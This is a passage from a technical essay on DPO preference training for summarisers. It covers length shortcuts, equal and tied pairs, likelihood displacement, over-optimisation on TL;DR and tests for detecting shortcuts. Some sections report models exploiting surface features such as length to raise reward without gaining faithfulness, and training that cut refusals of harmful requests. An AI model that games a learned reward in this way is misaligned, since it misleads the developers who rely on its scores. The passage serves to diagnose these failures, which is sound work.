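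The first invented dataset from the section on DPO shows the size of the effect. There, μ was (0.1, 0.3) for facts and brevity, Σ had 1 on the diagonal and 0.2 off it, and βθ settled at (0.08, 0.58). Now add as many equal pairs as there are ordinary ones, with a mean squared difference in brevity of 4, so that the typical length difference is twice that of an ordinary pair. The equal pairs have no factual difference and, because of the random labels, no average difference in brevity either. Averaging the two halves gives

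μ_mix = (0.05, 0.15)

Σ_mix = [ 0.5, 0.1 ; 0.1, 2.5 ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Solving Σ_mix βθ = 2μ_mix gives

βθ_facts = 2(2.5 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.15) / 1.24 ≈ 0.18

βθ_brevity = 2(0.5 × 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.05) / 1.24 ≈ 0.11

The weight on brevity falls by about four fifths, and the weight on facts more than doubles. With β = 0.1, one unit of brevity used to multiply a summary's probability by about 340 and now multiplies it by about 3. The weight on facts rises because the correlation between facts and brevity had kept it low.

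In the same example, a developer could instead label the equal pairs so that their average difference in brevity is −0.3, which cancels the bias in the ordinary pairs. Style-debiased DPO uses this principle. The developer could also add mirrored pairs, which have the same factual differences as the ordinary pairs but with every length difference reversed.

| Pairs added, as many as the ordinary ones | βθ for facts | βθ for brevity |
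|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Equal pairs, random labels | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Equal pairs, labels that cancel the mean | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Mirrored pairs | 0.20 | 0 |

Random labels do slightly worse than cancelling labels and mirrored pairs when all three are set up correctly, but they are harder to get wrong. If the cancelling labels average −0.9 instead of −0.3, the weight on brevity becomes −0.25 and the model prefers longer summaries. Using twice as many mirrored pairs as ordinary ones would also overshoot, to −0.19. Adding more equal pairs with random labels only moves the weight closer to zero. Mirrored pairs also require the developer to know the shortcut and measure it, whereas equal pairs act on any feature in which the two texts differ. *Style-Debiased DPO* acknowledges that random labels work better when pairs do not share a style, but does not test them.

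### Equal pairs in the hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues first tested the idea on the small neural network whose accuracy had levelled off at about 25% when the shortcuts pointed the wrong way. When equal pairs made up a quarter of the training data, its accuracy on the same test rose to about 70%. The advantage appeared only with large training sets, because with little data most of the error came from poor estimates of the weights, which equal pairs don't fix.

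They then returned to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the hotels. For each equal pair, they took two hotels of nearly the same true quality, gave one the best values for irrelevant details such as lobby size and the other the worst, and labelled the pair at random. They added these pairs to the original 5,000 comparisons so that the pairs made up 30% of the training data. As a control, they added the same share of equal pairs in which the irrelevant details followed quality as usual and therefore hardly differed. The table gives the accuracy on three kinds of new comparisons.

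| Equal pairs added | Details favour the better hotel | Details unrelated to quality | Details favour the worse hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| Small difference in details | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |
| Large difference in details | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

Both kinds of equal pair added the same amount of data in the control, so extra data can't explain the whole improvement. On the test where the details pointed to the worse hotel, training on pairs with a large contrast scored almost 10 points higher than training on pairs with a small one. A mixture in which only a tenth of the equal pairs had a large contrast reached 81.70% on that test.

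Small numbers of equally factual pairs also helped. In a separate series of runs over five seeds, Moya and colleagues raised the share of these pairs in the data from zero to a half. The first increase, to 10%, added 11.4 points on the hardest test, about half of the total gain.

The irrelevant details probably still had some influence on the model. If it ignored them entirely, its accuracy should be about the same in all three columns, unless the tests differ in difficulty. The researchers also knew in advance which details were irrelevant, whereas a developer training a summariser usually has to guess which features act as shortcuts.

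### Who decides that two summaries are equal

One objection is that someone has to judge whether two summaries are equally faithful, and developers who could do that reliably might not need synthetic rejected summaries. Moya and colleagues accept that exact equality is hard to verify, because people and reward models give only noisy estimates of quality. They reply that the two texts only have to differ much less in quality than in shortcut features. The hotels in their experiment were themselves only nearly equal.

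The two-feature example supports this up to a point. Suppose the pairs judged equally factual have a mean squared factual difference of 0.1, a tenth of that in ordinary pairs, and this difference is unrelated to brevity. The weight on facts then falls from 0.18 to 0.16, and the weight on brevity stays at 0.11. If the judge is so poor that these pairs differ in facts as much as ordinary pairs do, the weight on facts falls to 0.09, and most of the benefit to facts is lost. Moya and colleagues say it is still unknown how much mismatch the method can tolerate in general.

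Two summaries in a pair can be equal in one quality but not in another. The 16-word footbridge summary and a longer one that correctly adds the date and the cost are equally faithful, but the longer one is more complete. Random labels on such pairs would teach the model that completeness doesn't matter. The 28-word version above avoids this by making the same claims in more words, though readers would reasonably prefer the concise version. A developer therefore has to decide which qualities should stop influencing the model, and keep the others equal within each pair.

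Candidates for equal pairs should be easy to find. Chen, Yang and colleagues describe it as common practice to discard pairs whose responses are too similar in quality, as the developers of Llama 3 did. Synthetic data also contain candidates. In the fake-document recipe, for example, crowdworkers judged some of the rejected summaries faithful. Each of these could form an equal pair with its reference if the reference is also faithful and the two contain similar information. A language model can also rewrite a faithful summary in another style, and a checker can then confirm that no claim has changed.

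For developers who can't name the likely shortcuts, Moya and colleagues suggest taking pairs from different prompts. Two summaries of a report on a football match, for example, are equally useless as summaries of the footbridge article, whatever their style. Moya and colleagues compare their method with RRM, a 2025 method for training reward models that also adds neutral pairs without needing to know the shortcut. RRM gives these pairs a soft label of one half, whereas tie training picks a winner at random. Averaged over many pairs, the loss is the same. But a model could learn to ignore style in irrelevant summaries and still rely on it in relevant ones, so for summarisation I would not count on such pairs alone.

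### Ties in the loss, and a test on summaries

A developer can also tell the model directly that two texts are equal. Chen, Yang and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry model in DPO with older statistical models that allow a tie. In one of them, the Rao-Kupper model, a margin m gives the probabilities

P(chosen wins) = σ(m − a)

P(tie) = (e^(2a) − 1) σ(m − a) σ(−m − a)

where a is a threshold below which a judge may not notice a difference. They set e^a to 3, so that two texts with a margin of zero tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. Training on a tie pulls the margin towards zero, as random labels do on average, but harder. At a margin of 2 the pull is about 1.75 times as strong. Their other variant, based on the Davidson model, pulls more gently than Rao-Kupper.

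On the near-equal translations, the standard deviation of the margins was 13.2 for ordinary DPO without ties. Adding tied pairs reduced it to 4.8 with ordinary DPO and 1.3 with the Rao-Kupper version. The average margin on clear pairs also fell, from 8.2 to 2.4 and 2.9 respectively. Ties therefore weakened all preferences, but the Rao-Kupper version weakened unfounded ones much more.

They also tested summarisation on TL;DR, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The dataset doesn't mark ties, so for each post they treated the pair with the smallest margin under an earlier DPO model as tied, which covered about 15% of the data. They used PairRM, a model that compares texts, to measure how often the new summaries beat human-written ones. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered the win rate at nearly every distance from the reference model. The two variants that model ties avoided this loss,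 matching ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone while staying closer to the reference model. The 2025 version of the paper also reports that the variants outperformed DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

The drop with ordinary DPO is a warning for tie training, which uses the same loss, but the tied pairs in this experiment kept their original labels, along with any bias in them. A small margin is also weak evidence of equal quality, because a model that has learned a shortcut can give a small margin to a pair in which one summary has the preferred style and the other is more factual. PairRM judged which summary was better overall. If it rewards some of the same surface features as the training data, a model that relies on them less could lose comparisons without becoming less faithful.

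## Why training accuracy can rise without faithfulness

A summariser may reach 95% accuracy on its training pairs and nearly that on held-out pairs, while its new summaries contain as many errors as before. This can happen in four ways. The held-out pairs may share the shortcut, the synthetic errors may be ones the model hardly ever makes, training may make both summaries in a pair less likely, or the model may have learned to rank summaries without learning to write better ones. Each cause has a different remedy, so a developer needs to test for each separately.

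### Held-out pairs carry the same shortcut

Developers hold back part of their data to check that a model has not just memorised its training pairs. This check can't detect a shortcut if the same method produced both parts. If 95% of the rejected summaries contain padding, a model that always favours the shorter summary scores about 95% on both the training and held-out pairs.

In the experiments by Curci and colleagues, training on data from a single pair of models brought no benefit, even though training accuracy was about 27% higher than on the original data, which a language model had ranked. Length explains part of the gap. When Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the chosen answer was longer 82% of the time, with a median difference of 510 characters. But when two OLMo2 models wrote the answers, the chosen one was longer only 48% of the time, the median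 difference was zero, and the results were still poor.

Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the formatting, such as bold text and hash signs, of answers to school mathematics problems. The classifier scored a random chosen answer higher than a random rejected one 83% of the time for an OLMo2 pair and 100% of the time for another pair of models.

The link between formatting and the poor results is still indirect. Curci and colleagues assume the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers is the same in both datasets, but only the prompts were the same. A larger gap in real quality would also raise training accuracy. They did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, which they considered impractical with such varied data.

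A developer can test whether a model relies on a suspected shortcut by splitting the held-out pairs according to that shortcut. A model that has learned only to prefer shorter summaries gets every pair right when the chosen summary is shorter and every pair wrong when it is longer, but an overall accuracy of 95% doesn't show this. Matched pairs are a better test because their summaries barely differ in length or style.

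### Errors the summariser would hardly ever make

A model can also learn the right fact and gain almost nothing, because it rarely got that fact wrong. Suppose a summariser states something likely as certain in 10% of its own summaries, for example by writing that the footbridge repairs "will finish by October" when the article has "should", but gets the number of supports wrong in only one summary in 10,000. Learning the correct number would barely make its summaries more faithful.

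For example, a developer might train a summarisation model on pairs with swapped numbers and lower the log probability of the wrong number by 5. The error becomes about 150 times rarer, falling from one in 10,000 summaries to one in 1.5 million. With β = 0.1, this adds 0.5 to the margin, and the pairs count as correct. But the share of unfaithful summaries falls only from about 10.01% to 10.00%, because nearly all of them contain other errors.

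The DPO loss treats both errors alike because it depends on how much a summary's probability changes, not on its starting value. The probability of a rare error is even easier to lower. A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, a small change in its score changes its log probability by 1 − p times as much. The log probability therefore changes by almost as much as the score when p is 0.0001, but by only a tenth as much when p is 0.9.

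There is little direct evidence on how much this matters for summarisers trained with DPO. In contrastive learning, though, Adams and colleagues saw larger gains from incorrect summaries that the model was likely to write.

The closest evidence from preference optimisation comes from Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They studied four tasks, including summarisation, with a large preference model in place of human judges. They used IPO, a relative of DPO that pulls every margin towards a fixed target.

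One experiment varied whether each text in a pair came from the starting model or from one of two improved versions of it. Training worked better when at least one text came from the starting model than when both came from improved versions, even though the improved versions' texts were better. A larger contrast between the two texts did not make up for this. None of the texts contained inserted errors, so the experiment supports only the general point that pairs should resemble what the model already writes.

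A developer can test for this cause by sampling a few hundred summaries from the starting model, listing their errors and comparing them with the synthetic ones. A quicker check is to compute the probability the starting model assigns to each inserted error. If these probabilities are far below those of the errors in the model's own summaries, high accuracy on the pairs is a poor predictor of what the model will write.

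### Both summaries become less likely

The margin can be positive even when both summaries have lost probability. In this invented example, β is again 0.1.

| Summary | Log probability before | Log probability after | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −55 | −15 | −1.5 |
| Rejected | −42 | −80 | −38 | −3.8 |

The margin is −1.5 − (−3.8) = 2.3, so the pair counts as correct. Its loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.10, even though the chosen summary is now about three million times less likely than before.

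At a log probability of −40, the model would have written this exact text about once in 200 quadrillion attempts, so losing it does no harm. The danger is that other summaries with the same claims also become less likely and the model writes something worse instead.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the chosen text. They consider it benign if the probability moves to texts that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

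They found the catastrophic kind even when they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

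This happens because the model represents "No" and "Never" by similar vectors, so pushing down the probability of "Never" also pushes down that of "No". The update instead raises the probability of tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the difference between the two, which may have little to do with the meaning of "No".

For longer texts, Razin and colleagues derived a score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity):

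CHES = a · b − a · a

Here a is the sum of the vectors that the model computes at each position of the chosen text, and b is the same sum for the rejected text. A higher score should mean a larger loss of probability for the chosen text. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, taken from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. As predicted, the higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen texts lost. Edit distance did not predict the losses.

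Based on the score, padding should make displacement worse. Products between these vectors are nearly always positive, so each extra token in the rejected summary tends to raise a · b. Razin and colleagues found that the rejected text was often longer in high-scoring pairs. In a matched pair, a and b are almost equal and the score is close to zero, so the upward push from the chosen summary and the downward push from the rejected one roughly cancel. Matching should therefore reduce displacement but may not prevent it. Where the footbridge summaries diverge, "two" and "four" may be similar enough for some probability to move to "three" or "several".

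In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model identified the refusals, which were preferred over other answers. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, and a general reward model picked the preferred one. Training lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

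Picking the winner at random in these ties gave similar results. Tie training may have the same problem, since the equal pairs it deliberately adds are much like two refusals with a random label. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of why the loss allows this. Suppose a document has only three possible summaries, A, B and C, and that A and B start out equally likely. One pair in the data ranks A above B and another ranks B above A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B remain equally likely, whether the model writes each of them half the time or almost always writes C.

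A fall in the chosen summaries' probability doesn't prove harm. Developers often fine-tune the starting model on the chosen summaries before DPO. If the model already fits them about as well as it can, almost any further change makes them less likely on average. When Rafailov and colleagues trained models on TL;DR, win rates at first rose as the chosen summaries became less likely, and dropped only after their probability had fallen past a certain point.

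Besides logging the two implicit rewards separately, the developer therefore has to sample summaries before and after training and compare the claims in them.

### Ranking two summaries and writing one

A model ranks two summaries that are already written, but when it writes one it has to choose every token itself, often after wording that appears in none of the training pairs.

Training accuracy compares how much each summary's log probability has changed from its starting value, so it doesn't directly measure which summary is more likely. Suppose the log probability of the chosen summary rises from −50 to −49 and that of the rejected one falls from −42 to −44. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.3 and the pair counts as correct, but the model still assigns the rejected summary about 150 times the probability of the chosen one.

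Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy instead, the share of pairs in which the chosen text is the more likely one. They show that a model ranks a pair correctly only when the DPO loss on that pair is no higher than

−log σ(βc)

where c is the rejected text's head start, meaning its log probability under the reference model minus that of the chosen text. In the example, c is 8, so the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.37, and it has only reached 0.55. With a head start of 40, it would have to fall to 0.02.

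In practice, DPO rarely gets that far. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human preferences between chatbot replies. When the loss on held-out pairs was lowest, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order had switched to the right one, even though the margins had grown. They found the same pattern in two other models.

Finished chat models also ranked preference pairs poorly. On the AlpacaFarm preference data, four public models assigned a higher probability to the chosen text in only 40% to 42% of pairs. Dividing log probabilities by length raised this to 53% to 54%. The first figures are probably lower because people tend to choose longer texts, which have lower probabilities.

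Padded rejected summaries would have the opposite effect. In the first section's footbridge example, the reference model gives the chosen summary a log probability of −24 and the rejected one −41, so it ranks the pair correctly before any preference training. Chen and colleagues found that reference models rarely ranked pairs well at that stage, and the one exception they name was on a synthetic dataset, Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise.

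Readers also have to check which kind of accuracy a paper's formula implies. Ye and colleagues, who train summarisers for factual consistency, print the DPO loss with plain log probabilities and no reference model, so a positive difference would mean a correct ranking rather than a positive margin.

A model that is better at telling the pairs apart does not necessarily write better. Tang and colleagues compared offline training, on a fixed set of pairs, with online training, in which the model keeps generating new texts and a separate preference model labels them. They calculated the equivalent of training accuracy for each model on the original pairs. The offline models reached 60% to 70%, while the online models stayed at or just below 50%. Yet the best online models wrote better responses than the best offline ones on all four tasks, and their advantage was particularly clear in summarisation.

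Among the offline models alone, accuracy was almost unrelated to writing quality. No model, online or offline, did significantly better than chance at classifying pairs of its own texts. So a model can write well and still score 50%, and a developer can't solve the problem just by measuring accuracy on better pairs.

The direct test is to have the model summarise new documents at several points in training and score the summaries for faithfulness and completeness. If faithfulness stays flat, the other three causes could still be responsible. But if accuracy is also high on matched pairs with realistic errors, and the model has not shifted probability away from faithful summaries, the most likely remaining explanation is the difference between ranking summaries and writing them.

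### Over-optimisation on TL;DR

The gap between accuracy and quality can widen as training continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this in models trained against a separate reward model. They used one "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a second reward model on its labels. Optimising too hard against the second model can lower the score the gold model gives, because the second is an imperfect copy.

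Rafailov and colleagues found a similar pattern in DPO, IPO and SLiC, none of which uses a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR summaries, using seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. At values of β that let them move far, the largest models did best about a quarter of the way through one pass over the data. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy on the preference pairs had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO the relation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The loss did not predict the win rate any better than accuracy did.

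Length predicted the implicit reward of the models' own summaries much better for the smallest model than for the two larger ones. Adding Park and colleagues' length term to the loss did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse, so the models probably exploited other features as well as length.

This study comes closest to providing the evidence needed, since it measures accuracy, one shortcut and quality in the same summarisers. But it measures quality by GPT-4's overall preference rather than by faithfulness, and its pairs have human labels rather than inserted errors. A search found no summarisation study that reports training accuracy, a shortcut measure and faithfulness together. The claim that accuracy can rise without faithfulness in summarisers trained on synthetic errors is therefore an inference from separate results.

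### When higher accuracy goes with better output

Ranking accuracy can be informative while a model is still close to its starting point. Chen and colleagues followed Pythia 2.8B through DPO and had GPT-4 judge its responses to 500 training prompts. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Later the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on held-out pairs kept falling.

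A model can learn shortcuts even if it stays close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues found that length predicted the implicit reward better in models that had moved less from the reference. They suggest that a model with little room to change relies more on simple features.

Training accuracy is more trustworthy when the model wrote both summaries itself, because the errors are ones it really makes and neither summary carries another writer's style. The chosen and rejected summaries can still differ in style if the judge favours one style, or if faithful summaries tend to be written differently from unfaithful ones. Tang and colleagues got better results with texts from the starting model, which is consistent with this account. So is VERI-DPO, which made hospital summaries more faithful using pairs of the model's own samples.

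Training a model on its own samples is not enough, though, since the chat models that came to refuse less often were also trained on pairs of their own answers. Most of those pairs contained no real difference in the quality that the developer cared about. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead. Training on answers written by other models and labelled by people also avoided the drop in refusals. Synthetic errors can work too, as Lakara and colleagues found with their smallest summarisers.

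For summarisation, the closest equivalent to the filtered refusal data would be pairs of the model's own summaries in which a strict checker finds errors in only one. Refusal rates dropped again when Razin and colleagues kept more than 15% of their pairs, so a developer who filters this strictly can expect to discard most of the data.

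## How to detect a shortcut

The cheapest tests need only the preference pairs, so a developer can run them before training. They show whether the data contain a shortcut, but finding out whether the model has learned it requires tests during and after training.

### Comparing chosen and rejected summaries

A sensible start is to measure every summary's length, perplexity and overlap with the document, then compare the distributions as well as the averages between the chosen and rejected summaries.

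*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) compares the lengths of 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. The medians were 67 and 25, so a few very long answers don't explain the gap. The shortest hallucinated answer had 28 words, so at least half of the faithful answers were shorter than every hallucinated one. By contrast, the presence of a digit barely distinguished the two groups, since 71.1% of the hallucinated answers and 66.9% of the faithful ones contained one.

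Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and lower values mean more predictable text. It is e raised to the average negative log probability per token, so it separates fluency from length. In the first section's footbridge example, the reference model gave the summaries log probabilities of −24 and −41. If the summaries have 20 and 34 tokens, both have a perplexity of about 3.3, and the difference in log probability comes entirely from length.

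A gap in perplexity can come from factual errors in the rejected summaries, even when they aren't clumsily written. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) includes a test on FACTOR, a benchmark whose wrong options each change one fact in a true completion. Llama-3.1-8B gave the true completion the highest average log probability per token in 58% to 75% of cases, against 25% by chance. The edits hardly changed the style, so this result probably reflects the model's factual knowledge.

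Overlap with the source can also mislead. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) found that wrong answers in HaluEval, a collection of model-written hallucinations, overlapped more with the source than correct answers did. It measured overlap with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order. ROUGE-L alone detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.817. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random hallucinated text a higher score than a random faithful one, so guessing would score 0.5.

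Faujdar and Kadvani attribute the difference in overlap to ChatGPT writing the wrong answers to sound plausible and stay on topic. Length may be another reason, because ROUGE-L gives short texts low scores when the source is long. With a 60-word source, a correct two-word answer copied from it scores about 0.06, while a wrong 12-word sentence that shares eight words with it scores 0.22. A developer who finds a difference in overlap should therefore check whether it persists among summaries of similar length.

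### A length-only rule

The developer next tests how well length alone predicts the label by guessing that the shorter summary in each pair is the chosen one and counting how often the guess is right. If length is unrelated to the label, the guess will be right about half the time.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* reports that picking the shorter answer was right 95.9% of the time on HaluEval, where correct answers were 11.6 tokens shorter on average. On a version of TriviaQA with wrong answers added, the same rule was right 88.8% of the time with a gap of only 3.3 tokens.

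Other researchers had noticed the problem in HaluEval earlier. *Chainpoll* (2023) gives average lengths of 66 characters for the hallucinated answers and 14 for the clean ones. About 90% of the clean answers had fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the hallucinated ones. A rule that labels answers clean only if they have fewer than 25 characters would be right about 92.5% of the time on an equal mix of the two. The paper excludes the dataset and warns that success on it would not carry over to naturally occurring hallucinations.

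A score far below chance does not rule out a length shortcut. On the three parts of FACTOR, picking the shortest of the four options was right only 1.4% to 5.1% of the time, and the 2026 paper describes FACTOR as free of length cues. But if the scores are low because the correct option tends to be the longest, length still helps identify it. Ties could also explain the low scores, because the paper counts an item as correct only when the right option is shorter than every wrong one, and changing one fact often leaves the length unchanged. It is safer to report how often the chosen summary is shorter than, longer than and the same length as the rejected one.

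The developer should repeat the count for each type of document, since opposite patterns can cancel out in the total. The developer can also fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the difference in length, to see whether a gap of 20 words predicts it better than a gap of two.

Length can also predict errors that no one inserted. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested detectors on answers that models had written themselves. For a Llama model, the length of a single answer reached an average AUROC of 0.671 on three question-answering datasets. This was close to the 0.678 of eRank, a much more elaborate method, but well below the 0.784 of perplexity. So the error-insertion procedure may not have caused a difference in length, but the model can still learn that difference as a shortcut.

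### A source-blind classifier

Synthetic rejected summaries may differ from chosen ones in ways other than length. To look for these differences, the developer can train a source-blind classifier, which predicts which summary was chosen without seeing the source document. Faithfulness depends on both the summary and its source, so a classifier that does well without the source must be using something else.

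The idea of testing a model on only part of its input comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that the answer should depend on both sentences, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do poorly, but such models often do well. *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023) reports 69.4% accuracy from the hypothesis alone on SNLI, a standard dataset with these three labels, and 88.3% with both sentences.

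The clues come from how crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives the example of a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. To contradict it, the crowdworker wrote that she is "not taking money" for her sticks. For the neutral hypothesis, which the premise neither supports nor rules out, the crowdworker wrote that she is selling a stick to help provide for her family. Negation therefore becomes a sign of contradiction, and a purpose clause a sign of neutrality. Inserted errors in summaries can leave the same kind of clue, such as a stock phrase or an extra adjective.

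For preference pairs, the test could run as follows:

1. Split the data by document, so that both summaries of a document land in the same part.
2. Train a simple classifier on word counts, with the difference between the two summaries in a pair as its input.
3. Measure how often it picks the chosen summary in the held-out part.
4. Read off the words with the largest weights.
5. Repeat with a small language model, which can also pick up word order and tone.

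Using the differences between the chosen and rejected summaries matters because DPO also compares two summaries of the same document. A classifier given one summary at a time may miss that the rejected one is always two words longer, because the appropriate summary length varies widely between documents.

On HaluEval, a classifier that used only the words in the answer reached an AUROC of 0.966. According to the 2026 paper that reports this result, people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the classifier could succeed by telling human from machine prose. *Chainpoll*, however, describes the correct answers as ordinary ChatGPT output. If that is right, the classifier may instead have learned how an instruction to hallucinate changes a model's writing.

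High accuracy without the article does not always indicate a fault in the data. A reader can tell that a summary is unfaithful without seeing the article if it says the council will move the footbridge to the Moon. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* notes that using knowledge about the world may be a legitimate part of understanding language. Looking at the words with the largest weights helps to distinguish the use of such knowledge from a fault in the data.

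Low classifier accuracy is weak evidence that the data are free of shortcuts, especially if the classifier is small or was trained on few examples. It helps to test the classifier on pairs made with another recipe, but changing only the language model may not make the pairs different enough. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers trained on hypotheses by one language model worked much better on hypotheses by other language models than on human-written ones, apparently because the models leave similar traces.

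### Traces in hallucination test sets

The same artefacts can make a detector look better than it is. This matters because developers use such detectors to filter pairs and score summaries.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods, most of which use a model's internal activations. Four of its six datasets put a correct and a hallucinated answer in the same prompt. A control score based only on the word similarity between those two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The control needs the correct answer, so it is not strictly source-blind, but it has no access to the model.

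On RAGTruth, where human experts labelled text that models wrote from supplied passages, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and the control was also at chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that artefacts explain much of the field's reported progress. However, RAGTruth may also contain harder errors, so the drop does not measure the effect of artefacts alone.

Their best methods did reach 0.91 on HaluBench, which they treat as another set of freely generated answers. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) instead groups HaluBench with HaluEval, as datasets whose wrong answers were deliberately generated with a language model. If that grouping is right, RAGTruth is the only one of the six datasets that tests these methods on naturally occurring errors.

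Most of these results concern question answering. HaluEval also contains summaries, but nobody seems to have published a length-only or source-blind score for them. The closest result is from Faujdar and Kadvani, who report an AUROC of only 0.563 for ROUGE-L and describe the errors as subtle edits in long, otherwise faithful summaries. This suggests the summaries are better matched than the answers, but a classifier trained on them could still find traces that a fixed overlap measure misses.

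### Splitting accuracy by length during training

Once training starts, the developer should report accuracy separately for pairs in which the rejected summary is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. Suppose the rejected summary is longer in 900 of 1,000 held-out pairs. The table compares a model that always picks the shorter summary, one that picks by factual accuracy and is right 70% of the time, and one that picks by length in 80% of pairs and by factual accuracy in the rest.

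| Model | Rejected summary longer (900 pairs) | Rejected summary shorter (100 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the shorter summary | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Judges the facts | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follows length in 80% of pairs | 94% | 14% | 86% |

Overall accuracy ranks the models in the wrong order, so a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy would keep the one that ignores the facts. The gap between the groups is more informative. In this simple mixture, the gap equals the share of pairs that the model decides by length, and it is 80 percentage points in the last row. A model that had learned to prefer longer summaries would show a gap in the opposite direction.

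The smaller group needs enough pairs to measure accuracy precisely. An accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way with 100 pairs, and about 20 points with 20 pairs. A developer can make more pairs for this group by adding true details to chosen summaries until they are longer than their rejected partners.

A gap in accuracy between the two groups can also have causes other than a length shortcut. If the language model that generates the rejected summaries usually adds a false claim but sometimes replaces a true one with something shorter, the two groups contain different errors, and one kind may be harder to spot. Equal accuracy in both groups rules out only a length shortcut, and the model being tested may still rely on tone or wording.

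The source-blind classifier gives a broader split. *HypoNLI* (2020) uses the performance gap between an "easy" and a "hard" subset of inference examples to measure how far a model has overcome the hypothesis-only bias. For summaries, the easy pairs would be those the classifier gets right and the hard pairs those it gets wrong. The classifier must not have been trained on these pairs. The hard group will also contain mislabelled pairs, so someone should read a sample before attributing low accuracy there to the model.

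Correlation gives a finer measure of the influence of length, if it controls for faithfulness. *The First Token Knows* (2026) shows why this control matters, using a confidence score for question answering. For Llama on the PopQA dataset, the correlation between confidence and length shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 after controlling for correctness, because wrong answers tend to be longer and have lower confidence scores. On TriviaQA it shrank only from −0.23 to −0.18, so some sensitivity to length remained. A developer could run the same calculation on implicit rewards, with a faithfulness label in place of correctness.

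### Cutting the summaries short

Another test is to cut both summaries off early and check whether the model still prefers the chosen one. In the footbridge pair, the rejected summary begins "On Tuesday the Harwick town council" and the chosen one begins "Harwick will close the Mill Lane". Neither opening contains an error. If the margin is already large at this point, it can't be due to the word "four", which comes after the cut.

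In general chat data, the first words of an answer often carry much of the preference signal. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) truncated the answers in several preference datasets and trained models on what was left. When they used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one of these datasets, its length-corrected win rate on a chatbot benchmark rose from 21.5% to 24.9% with full answers and to 25.2% with only the first half of each answer. The gain disappeared with only the first quarter, which gave 21.1%.

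Reward models trained on truthfulness ratings showed a similar pattern. Accuracy was 0.85 with full answers, 0.84 with the first half, 0.81 with the first fifth and 0.64 with the first tenth. In a separate test, a DPO model differed most from its reference model in the first tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated data may improve scores while moving models further from what people value.

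An early signal is not necessarily a shortcut. One of the study's examples asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, and each answer gives its verdict in the first sentence, so a wrong answer deserves a low reward from the start. The study also doesn't separate style from substance in the opening words.

Synthetic errors make the test more precise because the developer knows where each error begins. The developer cuts the rejected summary just before its first error, cuts the chosen one to the same number of tokens, and computes the margin. The texts now have the same length and no inserted error, so accuracy well above 50% points to style, wording or the choice of what to mention first. The developer can then restore the text up to and including the error. If accuracy hardly rises, the error adds little to the model's preference.

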